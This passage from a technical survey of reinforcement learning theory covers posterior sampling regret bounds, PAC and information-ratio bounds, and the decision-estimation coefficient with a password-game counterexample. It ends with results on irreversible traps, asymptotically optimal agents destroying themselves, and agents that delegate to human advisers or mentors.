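The central step of the proof uses the fact that, given the history so far, the sampled MDP and the true MDP have the same distribution, so the optimal policy for each earns the same on average in its own MDP. Expected regret is therefore the expected difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. This difference shrinks as the posterior narrows. UCRL2 adds optimism to avoid underestimating the optimal reward, but averaging over the prior makes that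 unnecessary here.

The bound holds for any prior, and Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022) used this fact in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*. They considered a designer who doesn't know whether actions affect future states, for example in a health app that sends reminders to exercise. In their simulations with six states, a bandit algorithm did much worse than an MDP algorithm when actions affected future states, and much better when they didn't. They split the prior between the two possibilities. When the combined algorithm uses posterior sampling in both cases, it is PSRL with a different prior, so the 2013 bound already covers it.

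The 2013 bound exceeds the minimax rate for MDPs with the same rules at every stage by a factor of √(HS). In 2017, Osband and Van Roy removed the √S, but only for priors that treat each state and action independently. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the optimal rate of H√(SAT) for MDPs whose rules can vary by stage, under any prior.

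The obstacle was that each sampled MDP has its own value estimates for the next states, so its errors in probabilities and values are linked. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true MDP with the transition frequencies the agent has observed. This limits the extra factor of √S to the difference between the two sets of values, and they show that this difference stays small when regret is small. The bound still has a second term of order S²AH², up to logarithms. With 20 states, 10 actions and episodes of 30 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is larger than the main term for the first 72 million steps.

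### Worst-case bounds for posterior sampling

A Bayesian bound that holds for every prior does not imply a worst-case bound for posterior sampling. The minimax theorem shows that some policy has a worst-case bound, but that policy may not be posterior sampling. Dividing the Bayesian bound by the prior weight of the true MDP also fails, because the usual priors give every individual MDP zero weight.

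Researchers have changed the algorithm to get a worst-case bound. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) studies MDPs that never reset. The agent widens its posterior, draws a number of samples roughly proportional to S, the number of states, for each state and action, and plans as if it could choose the most favourable sample each time. A single draw could give the agent an unduly pessimistic model and make it miss a good policy, so it draws many to make it likely that at least one is optimistic enough.

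Agrawal and Jia originally announced worst-case regret of order D√(SAT) for long runs, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S. The journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, gives DS√(AT), the same order as UCRL2. Readers should therefore be careful with the stronger bound in older papers.

For episodic MDPs, other modified versions of PSRL reach the minimax rate in the worst case, for example by acting on a high quantile of the posterior instead of a random draw. Goo and Hong point out that the proofs for these versions don't apply to plain PSRL, and their own result for the plain algorithm is Bayesian. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that posterior sampling in MDPs had only Bayesian bounds. The plain algorithm therefore has much weaker frequentist guarantees in MDPs than in bandits, although Zhang and colleagues report that it usually does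 better in experiments than algorithms based on confidence bounds.

### Counting mistakes

A different kind of guarantee limits how many serious mistakes an agent makes. An algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is more than ε worse than optimal on only a limited number of steps. The limit must be a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon. Some theorems instead limit the time until the agent's average reward is within ε of the best.

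The approach goes back to two algorithms from around 2000, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's E³ and Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz's R-max. R-max treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it m times, and plans as if any unknown pair led to the highest possible reward forever. If the plan stays among known pairs, the agent's model is accurate and the plan is close to optimal. If not, the agent has a good chance of trying an unknown pair, which can happen at most m times for each of the SA pairs. E³ also separates known from unknown states, but decides explicitly whether to explore or to collect reward.

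Auer and colleagues criticise both algorithms for requiring the optimal policy's mixing time as an input. This is the number of steps before the policy's average reward settles to within ε of its long-run value, and it can be as long as D/ε. UCRL2 doesn't require it. Its average regret per step falls below ε after on the order of D²S²A/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the MDP with 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, their full formula gives about 3 × 10¹³ steps for ε = 0.1.

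With discounting, the upper and lower limits nearly meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2012 that any algorithm can make a number of ε-mistakes of order

SA · log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)ε²),

where ε refers to the normalised score between 0 and 1. A modified version of UCRL matches this up to logarithms if each action has only a few possible next states. With 20 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 200 million mistakes before the factor for δ. For episodic MDPs, Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill found limits in 2015 that differ by a factor of S. If ε is a share of the highest possible reward per episode, the number of episodes needed lies between orders of SA/ε² and S²A/ε².

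### PAC bounds and regret bounds

A PAC guarantee doesn't imply low regret. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) explains that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have a policy close enough to optimal. If that policy earns 0.01 less reward per step than the best one, the agent's regret reaches 10,000 after a million steps and keeps growing at the same rate.

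If an agent makes at most C/ε² mistakes larger than ε, for some constant C, its regret over a horizon T is at most about C/ε² + εT. A designer who knows T can choose ε to minimize this sum, which gives a bound of order C^(1/3) · T^(2/3). This is worse than √T, even though the 1/ε² dependence in the mistake bound is optimal.

The problem comes from using a single tolerance. If the limit of C/ε² holds for every ε at once, large mistakes must be much rarer than small ones, and the losses add up to at most 2√(CT), the usual rate for regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill named this stronger property Uniform-PAC in 2017. Auer and colleagues had used a related idea for UCRL2, limiting the number of steps in episodes with average regret above ε. If g is the gap between the best and second-best average reward of any policy, this limit gives expected regret of order D²S²A(log T)/g, plus a term that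 doesn't grow with T.

An agent with sublinear regret can still make infinitely many large mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will get a seriously inferior treatment would need a PAC bound, because regret combines small and large losses in one total.

PAC bounds for discounted rewards, like asymptotic optimality, measure an agent's performance from its current state. Auer and colleagues give the extreme example of a discount factor of 0, where an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward makes no mistakes by the PAC standard, even if it never visits the states with the best rewards.

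## What makes one set of environments harder to learn than another?

The regret bounds for finite MDPs grow with the number of states, so they are of little use in large environments. A room with 100 lamps has 2¹⁰⁰ states, one for each combination of lamps that are on. But an agent that knows each switch works exactly one lamp can learn which switch works which lamp by flipping 100 switches. A more useful bound would depend on how much the agent has to learn, and such a bound exists for bandits.

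### The cost of information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound Bayesian regret using the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best. They measure this uncertainty by its entropy:

H(A\*) = −Σ P(A\* = a) · log P(A\* = a), with the sum over all actions a.

Here A\* is the best action and P is the agent's prior. Entropy is zero if the agent is certain which action is best, and reaches its maximum of log K if all K actions are equally likely to be best. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

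The information ratio compares what the agent loses in a round with what it finds out:

Γ = (expected regret this round)² / (expected information gained this round about A\*).

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost of each bit of information about the best action. If the ratio never exceeds Γ̄, then Thompson sampling satisfies

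BayesRegret ≤ √(Γ̄ · H(A\*) · T).

The proof extends the earlier argument for bandits with K arms:

1. By the definition of Γ, expected regret in a round is at most √(Γ̄ × the information gained in that round).
2. For a given total of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when every round supplies the same amount. Regret over T rounds is therefore at most √(Γ̄ · T × the total information gained).
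3. The agent can't expect to gain more information about A\* than it lacked at the start, which is H(A\*).

The remaining step is to bound Γ̄ for each type of problem. With K unrelated actions, Γ̄ is at most K/2. If the average reward is a linear function of d known features of the action, Γ̄ is at most d/2. If the agent sees the reward every action would have earned, Γ̄ is at most a constant. Thompson sampling keeps the ratio low because, as in the K-armed case, the agent also learns a lot in rounds where its expected loss is large.

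With ten unrelated actions, 10,000 rounds and a uniform prior, the bound is about 339. If the prior puts 99% on one action and splits the rest equally, the bound falls to about 62. Structure among the actions lowers the bound even more. For a million equally likely actions described by ten features, it is about 831, whereas for a million unrelated actions it is far above 10,000 and therefore uninformative.

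Entropy can overstate how much the agent needs to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when actions are related, an approximate description of the true environment is enough for low regret and takes much less information to learn.

When Russo and Van Roy published their bound, they knew of no general lower bound that depended on the prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) proves one for an agent that chooses among K policies after getting advice from a scientific model. The lower bound depends on the entropy that remains after the advice, and Thompson sampling matches it up to constants and a factor of √(log K). This factor is only 1.44 in an example about the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, which has eight policies. Under these bounds, a model that removes three quarters of the entropy roughly halves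 the regret.

### A 21-bit password

Kosoy considered whether a similar bound could hold for every environment without traps. Let L be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, and let D be the environment's diameter. Regret would then be at most of order L^α · D^β · T^δ, for some constants α, β and δ with δ below 1. If this bound held, an environment that has a short description and lets the agent undo its mistakes would be quick to learn.

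Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal with a password of n + 1 bits:

- The actions are 0 and 1.
- The state is either "unlocked" or the string of up to n bits that the agent has typed since the terminal last cleared. At the start the string is empty.
- Each action adds a bit to the string. When the agent types bit n + 1, the terminal unlocks if the whole string matches the password, and otherwise clears.
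- In the unlocked state, action 0 keeps the terminal unlocked, and action 1 locks and clears it.
- The reward is 1 in the unlocked state and 0 in every other state.

If n = 20, the password has 21 bits, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, candidates. A wrong attempt takes 21 steps and rules out one candidate. An agent that never repeats a guess needs about a million attempts on average, or about 22 million steps.

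The description is short, because apart from the fixed rules of the game it contains only the 21 bits of the password. The diameter is small too. The longest journey starts just after a wrong first bit: the agent needs 20 steps to finish the failed attempt and 21 to type the password, which makes 41. (Kosoy gives n + 1, the journey from an empty terminal, but the argument works with either number.)

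Regret can exceed L · D · √T = 21 × 41 × √T = 861√T. That bound would put average regret per step below 1/2 after about 3 million steps. By then, the agent has made only about 141,000 attempts and tried 7% of the passwords. If the password is random, the agent has a 93% chance of having earned nothing, while an agent that knew the password would have earned almost 1 per step.

The bound also fails for any other exponent δ below 1 once n is large enough. After 2ⁿ steps the agent has tried only a small share of the passwords, so its regret for most of them is almost 2ⁿ. The proposed bound at that point is 2^(δn) times a polynomial in n, which is much smaller. Short descriptions and reversible mistakes therefore don't ensure fast learning. The standard bounds for MDPs still hold because they depend on the number of states, and this game has 2²¹ states.

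*An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes an episodic version, a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one leaf. The logarithm of the number of possible action sequences grows only in proportion to H, but in the worst case an agent has to search the leaves one by one. (Hidden states allow similar constructions.)

The password is hard to learn because the agent loses so much reward for each bit it gains. It needs only 21 bits to identify the password, but its first attempt yields about 0.00001 bits on average and almost always fails. If each attempt counts as one round, with a reward of 1 for success, the information ratio is about 135,000, compared with at most 5 for a bandit with ten arms. With this ratio, Russo and Van Roy's bound stays above the trivial one until about 1.96 million attempts, by which time a systematic search has covered 94% of the passwords.

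### The decision-estimation coefficient

The information ratio depends on the agent's current beliefs, and so on a prior. Foster and colleagues define a similar price for a whole hypothesis class without choosing a prior. In each round, the agent makes a decision π, such as which arm to pull or which policy to follow for an episode. Let f(π, μ) be the expected reward of π in environment μ, and f\*(μ) the highest expected reward of any decision there. Let μ̄ be a reference environment, which we can think of as the agent's current guess. The decision-estimation coefficient is

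dec_γ(μ̄) = min over p, max over μ in H, of E[ f\*(μ) − f(π, μ) − γ · D²(μ(π), μ̄(π)) ].

The expectation is over decisions π drawn from p. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of rewards and observations that π would produce in μ and in μ̄. If these distributions give each outcome o probabilities P(o) and Q(o), the squared distance is Σ(√P(o) − √Q(o))², summed over all outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no outcome in common.

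The formula describes a game in which the agent chooses how to randomise its decisions and an opponent then chooses the true environment. The opponent tries to make the agent's regret high, but is penalised if the agent's decisions would reveal that its guess about the environment is wrong. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act so that it either does well or learns something. γ sets how much regret a given amount of evidence offsets.

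Suppose the guess for a bandit with K arms is that every arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The opponent secretly raises one arm's chance to 1/2 + Δ. The agent's best reply is to pull every arm equally often, so it loses about Δ per round. The squared distance is about Δ² when the agent pulls the better arm, which happens in one round in K, and zero otherwise. The opponent therefore maximises Δ − γΔ²/K by choosing Δ = K/(2γ), which gives a score of K/(4γ). With ten arms and γ = 1,000, the score is 0.0025. Foster and colleagues show that the coefficient for the full class of K-armed bandits is also of order K/γ. It falls to order 1/γ if the agent can see the reward every arm would have given.

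If the guess in the password game is a broken terminal that rejects everything, only entering the correct password can show that the guess is wrong. When there are N possible passwords and the agent chooses uniformly at random, the opponent scores 1 − (1 + 2γ)/N. For 21-bit passwords and γ = 100,000, this score is still about 0.90, while the coefficient for ten-armed bandits is of order 0.0001 for the same γ.

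Foster and colleagues use a related example to explain why the formula compares whole distributions and not just average rewards. In their bandit, the last few binary digits of the best arm's rewards encode that arm's number. An agent that compares average rewards would need to pull each arm many times, but one that reads the digits needs to pull each arm only once.

### From the coefficient to regret

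The algorithm that goes with the coefficient is Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. In each round the agent:

1. estimates the environment from all the data so far;
2. solves the game above with this estimate as the guess;
3. draws a decision from the resulting distribution p and records what happens.

By the definition of the coefficient, the agent's expected regret in a round is at most dec_γ plus γ times the squared distance between the true environment and the estimate. Adding up the rounds gives

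Regret ≤ (largest dec_γ) · T + γ · (total estimation error).

For a finite class of |H| environments, a good estimation method keeps the total error to order log|H|, however long the run. Foster and colleagues prove an upper bound for a refined version of E2D and a lower bound for every algorithm. Without constants and most logarithms, the bounds are

lower: max over γ of min{ dec_γ · T, γ }

upper: min over γ of max{ dec_γ · T, γ · log|H| }.

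Both bounds use a local version of the coefficient, which leaves out environments whose best reward is much higher than the guess's. For K-armed bandits, substituting K/γ for the coefficient gives a lower bound of √(KT), the known optimal rate. As with UCRL2, the constants are too loose to predict regret in a particular problem. For example, one version of the lower bound includes a division by at least 6 × 2¹⁵, or about 200,000.

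The lower bounds that Foster and colleagues derive for standard problems show how much structure can help, or fail to. The comparison with the best rates ignores logarithmic factors and some dependence on episode length:

| Problem | Lower bound on regret | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with K arms | √(KT) | the same |
| Bandit with rewards linear in d features | √(dT) | d√T |
| Episodic MDP with S states, A actions and H steps | √(HSAT) | the same |
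| MDP with optimal values linear in d features | 2ᵈ | the same |
| The same MDP without randomness | d | the same |

In the last two rows, the agent knows that the total reward from each state and action, assuming optimal play afterwards, is a linear function of d known features. With 30 features, the agent has only about 30 unknown numbers to learn. This helps greatly in deterministic environments, but in some random ones regret still reaches the order of a billion.

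The coefficient also determines whether a class is learnable in a stricter sense than before, which requires a single bound that holds for every environment in the class and grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. For classes where the estimation error grows slowly enough, Foster and colleagues prove that such a bound exists if and only if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. Their proof also requires the class to be convex, but later work removes this condition. The set of all password games, for every n, is not learnable in this sense. An agent can learn each game if it lives long enough, but at any horizon there is some password so long that the agent has almost certainly not found it.

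### Eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced an earlier measure of difficulty, the eluder dimension, in 2013. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of decisions that can keep surprising the agent. For every decision in the sequence, the class must contain two reward functions that nearly agree on all the earlier decisions but clearly disagree on that decision. For linear functions of d features, this length is about d, up to logarithmic factors. For the 21-bit password game, it is about 2 million, because the agent can't distinguish between two untried passwords until it tries one of them.

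A small eluder dimension is sufficient for low regret, but not necessary. Suppose the terminal has a help button that displays the password. The game is now easy, but its eluder dimension is still about 2 million because the sequence of decisions can leave the button until last. The decision-estimation coefficient drops to order 1/γ, since the agent can press the button with a small probability in each round. Foster and colleagues prove that their coefficient is small whenever the eluder dimension is small, and also under several other conditions that researchers had proposed. Kosoy had listed finding a canonical measure of this kind as an open problem, and later credited them with significant progress on it.

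### The remaining gap

The upper bound contains log|H|, but the lower bound doesn't. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) explains that the lower bound includes only the difficulty of exploring, while the upper bound also includes the difficulty of estimating the environment. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ environments, log|H| is about 693. If the coefficient is proportional to 1/γ, the two bounds then differ by a factor of √693, or about 26.

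An agent may not need to identify the environment to act well. Foster and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that log|H| can be replaced by the logarithm of the number of decisions that might be best. For K-armed bandits, this gives a bound of √(KT log K). But the proof doesn't give an algorithm, and the coefficient must be computed over all mixtures of environments in the class. In MDPs, those mixtures can be so hard to learn that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

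Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, take a middle course. They group together environments that have the same optimal values, so the agent has to work out only which group the true environment belongs to. The estimation cost is then the logarithm of the number of groups. An earlier method of this kind relied on optimism to make the agent explore. The version by Liu and colleagues relies only on information gain, extending Xu and Zeevi's Algorithmic Information Ratio, and their coefficient is never larger than the optimistic one. In one standard type of MDP, this improves the regret bound from order T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million episodes, and without constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The method also works in hybrid environments, where the transition probabilities are fixed but an adversary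 chooses the rewards. (Another extension, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), covers imprecise beliefs.)

The √T result assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that planning one step backwards from any value function in the agent's class produces a function that is also in the class. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this a strange assumption, because adding a single function to the class can break it. The post describes the theory as well established for agents whose hypotheses are whole environments. For agents that have only a class of value functions, it is still an open question whether having the true value function in the class is enough for efficient learning, even when the environment is reasonably easy to explore. The researchers who posed this question conjecture that it isn't.

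### Structure and noise

These measures correctly classify password games as hard, but they don't set a standard for what an agent should be able to achieve in a world that contains some passwords. One option is to exclude such worlds. Ronca and De Giacomo, who study environments with a finite but unknown set of states, assume that random actions have a high probability of reaching every state. In the 21-bit game, random attempts succeed about once in 2 million, so Ronca and De Giacomo's theorem doesn't apply. Kosoy considers the assumption about random actions a useful start but clearly too restrictive.

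Her own proposal, which she calls epistemic regret bounds, begins with an ambiguity in Bayesian regret. We can describe a terminal with a random password either as 2 million possible environments, each with a fixed password, or as one environment that picks its password at random when it starts. Every policy has the same expected reward under both descriptions. But in the first, the benchmark is the best policy for the actual password, so the agent has very large regret. In the second, the benchmark is the best policy for a random password, so a search that never repeats a guess has no regret.

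Kosoy distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which the agent should reduce by learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is treated as chance. She argues that uncertainty about the password is aleatoric, because the agent can find the password only by brute force. But we need a rule for deciding which uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If we counted all uncertainty as aleatoric, every Bayes-optimal agent would have zero regret, including one that opens the wrong door and earns nothing forever.

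The rule she suggests comes from algorithmic statistics, which separates the patterns in a piece of data from its random details. Take a string x whose shortest description has L(x) bits. We can also describe x in two parts, as a program p that halts on every input, together with an input y that makes it print x. Require this description to be almost as short as possible:

length of p + length of y ≤ L(x) + c,

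where c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets this requirement. A record of a million coin flips needs about a million bits, but nearly all of them can go into y, since the program only has to copy its input. Its sophistication is therefore tiny. In the password game, the rules go into the program and the 21 random bits go into the input.

Let P be the sophistication of an environment and L the length of its shortest description. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of order

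P^α · 2^(η(L + c − P)) · D^β · T^δ,

up to logarithms, with δ below 1 and with α, β and η as further constants. Structured information would raise regret only polynomially, however long its description, and only patternless information would raise it exponentially. If η is 1, the 21 random bits contribute a factor of about 2 million, as a blind search requires.

She also suggests a version for a family of environments with a probability distribution over it. L and P then describe the distribution, and the bound applies to regret averaged over the family. A uniform distribution over passwords has a very short description, so the exponential factor becomes small. The agent still takes just as long to find the password, but the regret from searching now appears in an additional factor that depends on the family's dimension, in a sense similar to eluder dimension.

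Kosoy has proved neither bound and leaves the exponents unspecified. The password game proves only that no bound can be polynomial in the whole description length. The right allowance c is also uncertain, though she suggests it might be log L. Even a proven bound would be difficult to apply, because no program can compute L for every environment.

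## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes are permanent?

The regret bounds for bandits and MDPs assume that the agent can recover from anything it does. Kosoy points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this assumption is unacceptable for an agent that performs surgery or controls a spaceship, unless designers can train it in a completely faithful simulation.

Her definition of a trap compares scores in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Let V(s) be the highest normalised score the agent can get from state s, and Q(s, a) the highest it can get after taking action a there. The action leads into a trap if Q(s, a) is less than V(s). A mistake that takes a thousand steps to undo is not a trap by this definition, because the loss it causes vanishes in the limit. For an agent with γ fixed at 0.99, though, it is practically as bad as a trap, since a reward a thousand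 steps away counts for only 0.004% of an immediate reward. A loss that every policy suffers, such as the heat death of the universe, isn't a trap either, because V(s) already includes it.

### When the safe action is unknowable

The two-door example is a special case of a more general limit. Suppose the agent must make an irreversible choice early on, and no option is safe in both of two environments μ₁ and μ₂. A wrong choice costs at least c per step from then on. Let d be the total variation distance between what the agent sees before choosing in μ₁ and what it sees in μ₂. If we ignore the few steps before the choice, every policy π satisfies

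Regret(π, μ₁, T) + Regret(π, μ₂, T) ≥ (1 − d) · cT.

The agent's choice can depend only on what it has seen, so the probability of any given choice differs between the environments by at most d. The probabilities of choosing safely in μ₁ and in μ₂ therefore add up to at most 1 + d, and the probabilities of a wrong choice add up to at least 1 − d.

With two unmarked doors, d is 0 and the regrets add up to at least T. If a sign points to the correct door 90% of the time, d is 0.8 and the regrets still add up to at least 0.2T, so a single good clue doesn't make the class learnable. But if the agent can safely read any number of independent signs, it can bring its average regret to zero by reading more of them as the horizon grows. Traps rule out sublinear regret only when the agent can't get enough evidence without risking the trap.

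Some theorists measure regret in each episode from the state in which earlier episodes left the agent, rather than assuming there are no traps or resetting the environment. Falling into a trap therefore counts against the agent only once. Kosoy notes that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why Bayesian planning becomes hard

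A Bayesian objective avoids this problem because expected reward under a prior is well defined, and some policy maximises it, whether or not there are traps. But that policy is hard to find. Arumugam and Singh note in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* that exact Bayesian planning is intractable, so much of the research is about approximations. Posterior sampling works well without traps but fails with them, because acting on a false hypothesis even once can be fatal.

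A logic puzzle shows why even approximate planning is NP-hard when every hypothesis is deterministic. Take a list of m clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", each about three different variables. Finding values for the n variables that satisfy as many clauses as possible is a standard NP-hard problem. We can turn it into a planning problem as follows:

- There are m equally likely hypotheses, one for each clause.
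- The agent visits the variables in order and chooses true or false for each.
- If a choice satisfies the clause of the true hypothesis, the agent goes to Heaven and receives 1 per step forever. Otherwise it moves on to the next variable.
- If it gets past the last variable, it goes to Hell and receives 0 forever.

Planning for any single hypothesis is easy because the agent only has to make one clause true. But until it reaches Heaven, the agent sees the same thing under every hypothesis, so its plan is a list of n values. Over a long horizon, its expected score is the share of clauses those values satisfy, so the Bayes-optimal policy solves the puzzle by satisfying as many clauses as possible.

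The best score is 1 if all m clauses can be satisfied together, and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise. An efficient method with an error below 1/m could tell these cases apart, which is NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved a stronger limit. Even when some list of values satisfies every clause, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies at least a fraction 7/8 + ε of them, for any fixed ε > 0. Choosing the values by coin flips already satisfies 7/8 on average.

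The difficulty disappears if Hell sends the agent back to the first variable. The agent can then set every variable to true on the first pass and to false on the second, since at least one of these assignments satisfies any given clause. It reaches Heaven within 2n steps without knowing which hypothesis is true.

The number of hypotheses has to grow with the size of the problem. A belief about deterministic hypotheses is a record of which ones the data haven't ruled out. With ten hypotheses there are at most 1,024 records, and a computer can plan for each of them, but with 100 there can be about 10³⁰, which is too many.

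Kosoy wants an efficient planner that guarantees some fraction of the Bayes-optimal score, with a proof that no efficient planner can do much better. Her planner should also learn at close to the usual rates when there are no traps, and lose only a little when the traps are small. So far she has only speculated about how to build one.

### Curiosity and destruction

Asymptotic optimality seems easier to satisfy, since even an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that this standard is still dangerous.

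Their theorem applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that the true environment contains no Heaven, meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

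Suppose the event is the agent's destruction and the plan is to jump off a cliff. As in the earlier proofs about exploration, the argument uses a second environment that looks the same until after the agent's last jump. In that environment, one more jump would lead to maximal reward forever, so an agent that stopped jumping but kept coming to the cliff would repeatedly get less than the available value of 1. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep jumping as long as it keeps coming to cliffs. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7%.

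The proof needs the assumption about Heaven because an agent that already gets nearly maximal reward has no reason to try anything else. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result about opportunities that take up a positive share of the agent's time. They add that their conclusions hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including BayesExp and the version of Thompson sampling for general environments, even if Heaven exists.

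Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, since a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. That label can be too pessimistic, because destruction might be inaccessible only because someone has made the environment safer, for example by putting a fence along a cliff. The theorem also gives no time scale, and it applies to good events too, so the agent eventually brings about every good event that remains accessible.

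The main weakness of asymptotic optimality here is that it must hold in every computable environment. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to find out, while an agent designed for a narrower class of environments could rule out flying from what it knows about falling. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring, which makes it fail this standard, can be reasonable. Asymptotic optimality in all computable environments does seem a bad goal for an agent that can be destroyed, but this doesn't make AIXI safe, because its prior can still be wrong about which actions are dangerous.

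### Delegating to an adviser

The limits so far apply to an agent that has to learn by acting. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn from a human adviser by letting them choose an action on its behalf. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some ε. An adviser can meet these conditions and still perform quite poorly. For example, a bandit has no traps, so an adviser who picks arms at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegated to them could have high regret.

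The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both how the MDP works and how the adviser behaves. It already knows the reward for each state. It then uses a cautious version of posterior sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis from current beliefs and follow its optimal policy for a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, check whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, take it.
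3. Otherwise, delegate and watch what the adviser does.
4. Update on everything observed, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The check in step 2 works because the adviser never enters a trap. If the true hypothesis is still under consideration and assigns a nonzero probability to the adviser taking an action, that action must be safe. The algorithm allows actions the agent has seen the adviser take in the same state, and also actions that all its remaining hypotheses agree on, though Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as taking only the first kind.

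Delegating also helps the agent learn which hypothesis is true. The agent delegates when the adviser would take the action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, but with probability zero under some other hypothesis. If the adviser takes the action, the agent can rule out the other hypothesis. If the adviser repeatedly doesn't take it, the hypothesis the agent drew becomes less likely. In the two-door example, delegating once gets the agent through the right door.

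For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret under every hypothesis is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (b + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and b is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises by about the same factor. The bound is a frequentist guarantee in environments with traps. Kosoy derives it from a Bayesian bound for a uniform prior by multiplying by N, the inverse of each hypothesis's prior weight.

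The bound is useful only for very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, b = 30 and C set to 1, it falls below 1 only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about a billion steps. The designer also has to choose γ in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for environments that needn't be finite MDPs. Mentee has a prior over all computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action under its current beliefs.

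Suppose the truth has positive weight under both priors, the priors have finite entropy, and Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded. Then, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results hold because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If its probability of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, it would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible. Once Mentee can predict what following the mentor would earn, it won't keep choosing something worse.

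The mentor can be far from optimal. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty of 30 per step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor did. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was favourable to Mentee because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and Mentee's hypotheses fitted the grid well.

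Neither theorem guarantees that Mentee is safe. It explores by deferring to the mentor, so its exploration is as safe as the mentor's own behavior. But when it isn't deferring, it may take an action that it wrongly expects to be good.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent addresses this weakness by judging every plan by its worst value in any environment it still finds plausible. Cohen and Hutter combined pessimism with a mentor in 2020. The approach depends on keeping the true environment in the plausible set. If the true environment has prior weight w, an inequality that Jean Ville proved for fair betting games implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δw. So if the agent keeps every environment with at least that much weight, then with the same probability a plan's true value is at least as high as its worst value in the set.

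Under one simple rule, the agent acts alone only if its plan's worst value across the plausible environments is at least as high as the best value the mentor could achieve in any of them. With probability 1 − δ, such a plan is never worse than following the mentor. Suppose the agent at the two doors is 99% confident in door A, and the designer sets δ to 5% and assumes that w is at least 1%. The threshold is then 0.05%, so both environments remain plausible. Each door has a worst value of 0, so the agent asks for help.

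Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent might never do anything new, like the paranoid agent that never raises its arm in case this leads to Hell. A mentor who raises an arm and comes to no harm provides evidence that the agent couldn't safely get itself. The designer still has to put a lower limit on w, and for a large class that limit will be tiny. If w is one in a million, the threshold is one in 20 million, and many strange hypotheses will pass it.

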